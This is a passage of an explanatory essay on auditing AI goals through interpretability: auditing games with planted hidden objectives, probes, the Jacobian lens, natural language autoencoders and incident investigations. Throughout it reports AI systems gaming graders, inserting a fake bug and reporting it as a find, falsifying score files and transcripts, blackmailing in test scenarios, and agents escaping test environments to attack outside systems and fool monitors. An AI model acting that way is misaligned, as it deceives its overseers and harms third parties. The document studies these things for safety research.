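Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to a version of the reward-model sycophant. Its invented documents describe a fictitious paper, attributed to a University of Oxford group, that lists the 52 errors. The team trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic text that included none of these documents. They gave the tools to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the published game. To win, an agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models; listing the behaviours was not enough.

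| Training data the agent could search | Adding a natural language autoencoder | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some agents found the cause | No help |
| All stages of training | Agents found the cause more often | No help |
| Pre-training only | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable help |

When the agent succeeded without training data, it typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read the explanations for the model's response. Some explanations, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. In separate tests, explanations sometimes named the Oxford study. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for individual behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

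The information was in the model and the new tool could retrieve it, which answers the main objection to the 2025 game, that its auditors had succeeded only by finding the right documents. The tool began as a copy of the sycophantic model, so its own weights already contained traces of the documents, but an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy.

The setup still relied on some prior knowledge. The team placed the autoencoders just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from natural language autoencoders trained about two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The tool mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours they had already seen to a common cause, and did not significantly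 increase the number of such behaviours they found.

The agents' expectations also affected their results. Those that could search only the pre-training data did better than those that could search everything. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked mostly there. Agents with only the pre-training data searched for terms such as "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately.

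### False statements in the explanations

Natural language autoencoders often produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one falsely stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about the general subject were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

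Anyone can check these claims by reading the text, but auditors are more interested in claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser, itself a language model, could infer things that the activation does not contain. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, which is possible even if the text describes it wrongly. Suppose a verbaliser wrote "wants to deceive its grader" for every coding task with automatic tests. The reconstructor could learn which activations go with that phrase, and the reconstruction score would be high whether or not the model wanted to deceive its grader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that users still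 judge these tools mainly by this score, despite the original team's warning that nothing in the training objective forces the explanations to be faithful.

A better score does not always mean a better tool for audits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the autoencoders' explanations reveal, for example, that a misleading hint affected an answer or that the model invented a fact without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training could lower it on some. Extensions to the method, some of which draw on several layers and positions at once, reduced the number of false claims in the explanations.

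Even an accurate word can mislead an investigator. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team therefore thought the model had more likely registered the mismatch than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of which features influenced the answer supported this reading by showing that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

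Researchers who can't check a model's belief directly can still test whether the tool's explanations change when the belief should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's suspicion that it is being tested, which could make it behave better in an audit than elsewhere. The explanations mentioned testing more often during evaluations than in ordinary use. Making the test prompts more realistic either reduced these mentions or left them unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed them in the expected direction. These results suggest that the explanations track something real, but how often they mention testing is a poor measure of how often the model suspects a test. In a blackmail test, the tool detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

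### Fifty-six models with different secrets

A single planted objective may happen to suit a particular tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The team installed the behaviours using either documents that describe them or example conversations that demonstrate them. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method used only examples of answers that reveal nothing, while the stronger one also penalised the original confessions.

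An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool raised this to 58.0%. It has another model write many varied openings, which the model under study continues as plain text, outside the chat format. With a similar tool, which makes the model under study write the user's messages, the rate was 53.2%. Anthropic's team had noticed in 2025 that the sycophant revealed more when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, probably because it had been trained to keep its secret only on the assistant's side.

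Tools that use the model's internals helped less, and their value depended on how the team had trained the model. The table gives the average change across five such tools, compared with conversation alone.

| How the team installed the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
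| Documents | Stronger | –3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | –3.8 points |

The reward-model sycophant also learned its objective partly from documents, so the earlier games may have favoured these tools. In *AuditBench*, one case where they helped was a document-trained model that was unusually sceptical of laws on AI. The agent discovered this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, but in 15 with either of two tools that did not use internals. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. When the agent could make that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent discovered the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

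Agents sometimes had the right evidence and did not use it. One model secretly wrote expected test answers into its code, and its sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Low success rates therefore partly reflect the weaknesses of a small agent, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect agents to make better use of the evidence they have as they improve. Other tools gave false leads. Steering a model to be more honest often made it confess to misalignment it did not have, and agents with this tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

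### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Investigators who have a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on the openings of 10,000 ordinary texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five positions:

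$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\Big)$$

The texts $x_n$ were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the difference still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the team added this vector to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by promoting high-growth stocks. An agent that saw such results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. The best agent that could only converse did so for 39% with 50 questions.

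Minder and colleagues see this success as a warning. Since every example in a narrow dataset concerns the same subject, a network can lower its loss by representing that subject on every input. They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the telltale direction with those of the original model. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text. Adding even one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces. With equal numbers of each, the agents no longer scored well in any setting, though the planted beliefs also became weaker in some models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

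The agents did about as well when the fine-tuned models were compared with much earlier versions from before chat training. This probably shows that narrow training leaves a strong mark, since the planted subject still stood out among the many effects of chat training. It might instead suggest that the method can pick one goal out of everything else a model has learned.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap made the comparison one neuron at a time in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Each neuron, a single unit of a feed-forward layer, writes in only one direction, so researchers can study what it contributes as well as what activates it. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because each responds to unrelated inputs. But in *Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

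Shone and Dunlap's comparison covers models with *backdoors* (behaviours triggered by a particular cue), models with emergent misalignment, and models that had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. Fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had from pre-training, and the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Some of their auditing methods work from the weights, so an investigator does not have to guess which prompt would trigger the behaviour. They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so the training would look successful in a test of the model's answers even though its neurons suggest that the knowledge is still there.

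To find which features cause a behaviour, OpenAI first selects the features that differ most between two models, then steers with each to see whether it produces the behaviour. The company notes that the largest differences need not be the cause, so the first step may discard the features that matter most. The method also requires two closely related models. Developers usually have earlier versions of their own models, but if a goal develops gradually over a long period of reinforcement learning, the difference between versions will also include everything else the model learned in that time.

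### From planted objectives to ordinary ones

Tools that work on planted objectives may not help with behaviour that arises in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with thousands of unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 attempts that a short program returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the program's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

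An agent had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations. All three tools had helped in auditing games, but none improved these predictions. The result held for two target models and for agents from three companies. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see these, and the tools rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

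Most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues think that more sophisticated behaviour, such as fooling a grader, might have clearer internal representations. Because they excluded tools that change activations, their result counts against inferring causes from readings of activations alone, but not against experiments like the one that linked reward-model features to chocolate. If a reading suggests that a model "viewed" a forbidden shortcut as legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model would not have taken the shortcut otherwise, which a reading cannot establish.

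Internal tools have had some success with unplanted behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, and before the prompt gave any plausible sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. As in the 2025 game, an internal reading led investigators to the data that explained the behaviour. A case involving Claude Mythos Preview is more relevant to goals. The model broke a rule against using macros, a programming shortcut, and added a line to its program stating that it had used none. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's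 interpretability team now devotes substantial effort to investigating real misbehaviour, where there is no planted answer to confirm a diagnosis.

Planted objectives may be easier to find than ordinary ones in some ways and harder in others. The sycophant had read documents that described its objective, so the verbaliser had an existing concept to name. A tendency that emerged from rewards over millions of tasks might have no name or written description. But researchers train models to hide planted objectives, whereas a model from ordinary training might not conceal its goal. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the simpler case, in which the model does not hide its goal. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The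 harmless models matter because an auditor who knows that something is wrong can keep guessing until a guess fits, while the auditor of a new model must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong. Two harmless models are too few to estimate how often an audit would raise a false alarm.

The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied could provide a more realistic test. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew during ordinary reinforcement learning, and experiments on their beliefs have already measured it. Auditors who do not know those results could examine an early and a late version and say which is more responsive to its grader, and in which tasks. There would be no invented documents to give the answer away, and the training would be as broad as a real product's.

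## Reading intentions from the activations of deployed models

When a deployed model does something alarming, investigators have no planted objective to check their findings against. They therefore tend to ask narrow questions, such as whether the model suspected a test, believed its target was real or recognized that it was cheating. These questions concern the model's state at a particular moment, and activations are a natural place to look for answers because the network computes them anew for every token. The kind of goal that worries people, however, would have to persist across many such moments.

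### Training and testing a probe

The simplest tool is a probe. Suppose developers want to know when a model suspects a test. They collect a set of prompts $P$ that should raise the suspicion and a set $N$ that should not, record the activation $h(x)$ at one layer for each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

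The probe scores a new input as $v \cdot h$ and flags it when the score passes a threshold. The direction $v$ reflects every average difference between the two sets, so if the prompts in $P$ are also longer, the probe may detect length. Careful builders therefore vary the wording and the task within each set.

Developers then test the probe on examples they did not use to build it, and measure how often it detects the property and how often it raises a false alarm. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when the property is rare. If one transcript in 1,000 contains cheating, 100,000 transcripts will include 100 that do. A probe that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts will flag 1,089 in total, of which only 90 contain cheating.

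Probes also fail in ways that such a test can miss. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes a 2021 finding that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to encode a single concept, until the researchers tried another dataset. Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. Henry, who also builds probes, says they detect the presence of a concept, not an intent.

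Researchers can also steer a model with such a direction, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, the model never took the misaligned action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and in more than 80 it said it suspected a test. Some of the directions Anthropic used were as simple as the difference between a sentence calling the scenario fictional and one calling it real. Henry reports that steering the model away from such directions made it voice less suspicion and, for some directions, led it to take misaligned actions in up to 8–9% of cases. Most settings gave rates of 0–5%, and random directions had neither effect.

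The score of zero therefore depended partly on the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and notes that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, at about 11%. But a model that behaved well only because it expected to be caught could have responded to the steering in the same way.

### Reading words from the middle layers

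A probe can detect only a concept that somebody thought to look for. The *Jacobian lens* instead ranks every token in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce it, now or later. Anthropic's interpretability researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The method starts by asking what a small change to the residual stream in a middle layer would do to the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. The derivatives that answer this form a matrix, the Jacobian. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$, and then apply the model's usual output step:

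$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the same position or a later one, $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for tokens, and "norm" is a standard rescaling. If a change in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 1. Averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one text. An older method, the *logit lens*, leaves out $J_\ell$ and applies the output step directly, which works well only in late layers.

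The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end.

The team compares these representations to the *global workspace* in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison by contrasting a plan someone can describe with the unnoticed processing that adjusts their posture. The paper claims that the model can report on these representations and reason with them, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

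### Testing the readings

A word on the list might have no influence on the answer. To find out, the researchers exchange two words inside an activation and leave everything else in place. If the columns of $V$ are the lens directions for the two words, then

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amounts of the two directions in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Amounts of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" become 0.5 and 3.

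One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers even though it wasn't in the prompt, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the corresponding new answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

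Exchanging the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did. This suggests that the model used "spider" before it had the number, and that the "spider" direction didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer "8". The team also built ordinary probes for the intermediate concepts and split each into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the team prevented the remainder from reintroducing the concept through the lens directions, the 28% fell to 6%.

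Other behaviour did not depend on these words. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The workspace paper warns that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the representations that the lens can read. Finding nothing suspicious on the list therefore does not rule out such behaviour.

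The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and gives little weight to groups with poor readings. This version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

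### Considering blackmail and attempting it

The team applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario, in which an AI assistant reads emails about an executive's affair and learns that the same executive is about to shut it down. The list included "leverage" as the model read about the affair, "threat" and "survival" when it read about the shutdown, and "threatening" and "murder" just before it replied.

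Yet in 180 ordinary runs across six versions of the scenario, the model never attempted blackmail. An alarm triggered by those words could have been a false prediction of the model's behaviour even if the words accurately described what it represented. The same words could come from a model that only recognises where the story is heading, one that considers blackmail and rejects it, or one that intends to carry it out.

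"Fake" and "fictional" appeared as well, and the team removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments. The model then said it was in a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused and gave moral reasons. Like the earlier steering experiment on the same model, this shows that suspicion of a test contributed to the model's good conduct but usually wasn't needed for it.

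### Features with the same label and different effects

Researchers normally label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show that two features can match in both respects and still do different things. When a model answered that grass is green, two features for "green" were active on the same token. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered when the question was about the code for green on a computer screen.

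The two "green" features influenced different later features. One led to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green", while the other led mainly to features for numerical colour codes. The team estimated these connections from the weights, adjusted for how often the features are active together.

The same problem arose when the team looked for features related to desperation that might cause blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers strengthened several "desperation" features in turn, and only one made the model blackmail the executive. That feature was connected to others about acting on desperation, while the rest were connected to features about discussing it. An auditor who saw one of the other features active and relied on its label might have raised the alarm over a model that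 was only reading about a desperate person. Strengthening a feature artificially also shows only what it can cause, not whether it is ever that strong in ordinary use.

Adding connections to the usual feature descriptions improved predictions only modestly, in results that Goel and colleagues call preliminary. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to guess which feature in each group would change an answer. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random ordering averages 0.5. Claude scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 with the connections added.

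Tracing connections can also correct a misleading impression of intent. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When each question came with a statement that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced the errors to attention. "Harm detection" features in the keys combined with a "refusal" feature in the queries to lower the attention scores of the correct answer, so the heads that normally select it did not attend to it. Weakening the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Such a mechanism can produce wrong answers without any plan to deceive, although someone who saw only the answers could easily suspect that the model was trying to mislead a dangerous user.

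### Internal signs of cheating

The lens has also picked up signs of cheating that developers had not planted in the model. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in an operating-system kernel and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens's list included "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and then "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. In another test, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded it. The list included "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

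A suspicious word can have an innocent explanation. In a third test, a tool returned a wrong value and the model replaced it with the right one without saying so. The word "hiding" had appeared before the tool returned anything, which the researchers attribute to instructions describing tool calls as private.

These are single cases, and the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong. For a more systematic test, the team used saved versions of a model from earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues. That model had first been trained on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. It then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on real training environments and became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training made it behave well in chat but left some misbehaviour in agentic coding.

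The team gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the top ten in the middle layers. Half the requests did not mention tests, so there was nothing to cheat on. When the team made the reply begin with "I" and read the activations at that token, almost none of these words appeared in a version that had never seen the documents. Many appeared in the cheating version, and safety training reduced the number without eliminating it. No version showed the signal on requests unrelated to code.

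The signal was already substantial in the version of the model that had been trained on the documents but had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so it cannot distinguish a model that has learned to cheat from one that has only been trained on a lot of text about cheating. A detector used in a product would also need a false alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic, which 40 prompts and one clean version cannot provide.

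A list of words about deceit also helps to detect cheating only if the model represents cheating as deceit. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* points to research from the organisation FAR, in which models trained to cheat stopped representing cheating as deception. When asked, some of those models would call cheating desirable. MacDiarmid's model still associated cheating with deception, perhaps because its documents had described the tricks as tricks. A probe for deception could miss cheating in a model that had lost this association.

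### What the models took to be real

In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Whether the models had been reckless depended on whether they believed the systems were real. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently believed its targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a longer assessment in September, because the claim had relied on what the models said they believed.

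In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection that most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. When investigators showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had done so about 1% of the time.

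The investigators also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they inserted stronger evidence of a real network just before the model settled on the upload, it admitted that the network might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%. The share of runs in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When they added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route to the upload in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

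These experiments did not use the model's internals, but the investigators also searched those for unspoken doubts. They used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, and the *T-lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. T-lens values for words such as "perhaps" were raised at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. The model explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 steps. At 44 of these, the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the model's nearby words did. At a payment page, for example, the model wrote about a simulated checkout while the autoencoder's text described a real one.

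Anthropic concludes that this is only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. That caution seems right, because the payment page was real, and the network that writes the explanations could have inferred this from what the activation contained about the page. The explanations also described some of the model's later answers as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that this may just accurately describe the text, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation.

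An unreleased research model in another of the incidents gave a similar result. Asked what it would do if it knew its target was real, it said in 225 of 300 answers that it would not attack, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task. The autoencoder's text showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and in none of the answers where the model stopped. If the rate were 10 in 210 in both groups, a group of 60 answers would still contain no such sign about 5% of the time by chance, so the contrast is informative only if the model stopped in many answers.

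The activation readings were therefore consistent with the other evidence but added little to it. Anthropic puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Yet written reasoning had misled the company in July. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled an automated monitor in a later test. The monitor accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident.

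### A state at one moment and a lasting goal

Even a correct reading of what Mythos 5 believed was real would have stayed correct for only part of the incident. The investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems. Soon after it decided on the upload, it acknowledged that they could in up to about 88% of its answers. Within 200 more steps, the figure was about 15%. It fell almost to zero after software condensed the long transcript, then rose to about 40% when the software condensed it again.

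The model was also inconsistent about stopping. It stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to leave other systems alone came at the end of the text, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. The investigators call this momentum. They found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned exercise, so the dangerous tendency may have been to continue whatever the model had already begun.

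A reading is better evidence of something lasting if it recurs when the prompt gives no reason for it. In the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of replies, even when the user had asked for 17 times 23. The two words never appeared in a version without the hidden objective. They seem to be a lasting part of how the model represents itself, but they don't show what it wants to do about reward, which the researchers already knew from training it.

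A lasting preference may also have no effect on what the model does. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started the model's reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became much more prominent in the lens than it did in the base model. In 88% of cases, though, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, and its text showed no sign of the objection.

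Training can change which states a model enters. The workspace team took unfinished tasks from Haiku 4.5's training environments, interrupted them with a question about principles, and trained the model only on a thoughtful answer to that question. The model then behaved better on uninterrupted tasks. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the lens during those tasks, and removing them largely undid the improvement. Training had changed the weights, and the new weights affected behaviour by producing these states. An investigator who recorded the states during one task would still have to find out how widely they occur in others.

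### An inquiry without internals

The investigators of another AI break-in seem not to have used activations. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

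Henry searched METR's 91-page account for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, and reports the same for OpenAI's 51-page account. The missing words do not prove that nobody looked inside the model, but METR also stated that it could not query the main model involved and that, according to OpenAI, its researchers could not either. The investigators worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning.

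The agents had tried to tamper with that evidence. They believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and researched how to alter or delete them. METR found successful small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better ones it had missed. Activations would have provided a second source of evidence that did not depend on what the agents chose to write. OpenAI said that the monitor of written reasoning it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. The failure therefore came partly from not using tools that already existed.

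### Why two laboratories changed course

Interpretability tools were also poorly suited to such an episode. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models reasoning at length in complicated environments. This was one reason they moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier said in an interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of understanding enough of the messy details to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

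The team now chooses tasks that stand in for a real safety problem and let it measure progress. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example of influential work was Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested. The experiment needed only a direction in the model's activations and a measure of its behaviour, so nobody had to reverse-engineer the model.

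In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurable result. Yogesh also warns that a tool that writes fluent explanations can invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. The results on "desperation" lend some support to the objection, since a label that seemed adequate concealed what the feature did. But the team discovered this by steering each feature and watching the model's behaviour, the kind of check the pragmatic approach recommends.

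Urgency played a larger part in Anthropic's change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team needs to explain real misbehaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. Investigations of incidents often depend on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted or what in its context drove the decision, and a partial method can help with both. Translating activations into text has also proved easier than giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has been difficult.

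Anthropic now runs monitors based on such translations on deployed models. According to Lindsey, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Nanda has argued that such a monitor is still worth having if it provides some signal and its mistakes differ from those of the other safeguards. If one monitor misses 20% of incidents and a second misses 30%, together they miss 6% when their failures are independent, but as many as 20% when both miss the same incidents. In the Mythos 5 incident, the reasoning that persuaded the model's reader that nothing was real might also have shaped the activations that a second monitor would read, so their failures might not have been independent.

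## Why one mechanism may fit several goals and several futures

Better tools could make readings of a network's activations more accurate. But even with a perfect record of everything the network computes, investigators would still have difficulty inferring its goals from that record and predicting its behavior from those goals.

### The same behaviour from opposite rewards

AI researchers met a version of this problem when they tried to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000 and noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another. They therefore preferred rewards under which the observed behaviour does much better than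 the alternatives.

That approach assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function $R$ together with a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Every reward function is compatible with $\pi$, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Even complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

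The most striking case is an agent that maximises $R$ and another that minimises $-R$. Suppose that both always choose tea over coffee:

| Agent | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of $R$ | 1 | 0 | Take the highest | Tea |
| Minimiser of $-R$ | –1 | 0 | Take the lowest | Tea |

If $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward what $p$ does with its negative, then

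$$(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R) = \pi$$

Moving the coin in CoinRun separated two explanations because they predicted different moves. These two explanations predict the same moves in every situation, so no new situation could separate them. But someone who wanted to help the agent would need to know which one is right. The helper should bring tea if the agent wants what $R$ rewards, but coffee if it wants what $-R$ rewards and always fails to get it.

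Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing the signs of both makes that program only slightly longer. Some absurd explanations are close to the shortest possible, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. A sensible explanation of a person is longer because it must record how that person falls short of their aims, for example how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and do not prove it, and the lengths depend on the programming language. They conclude that observers need *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply. People seem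 to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

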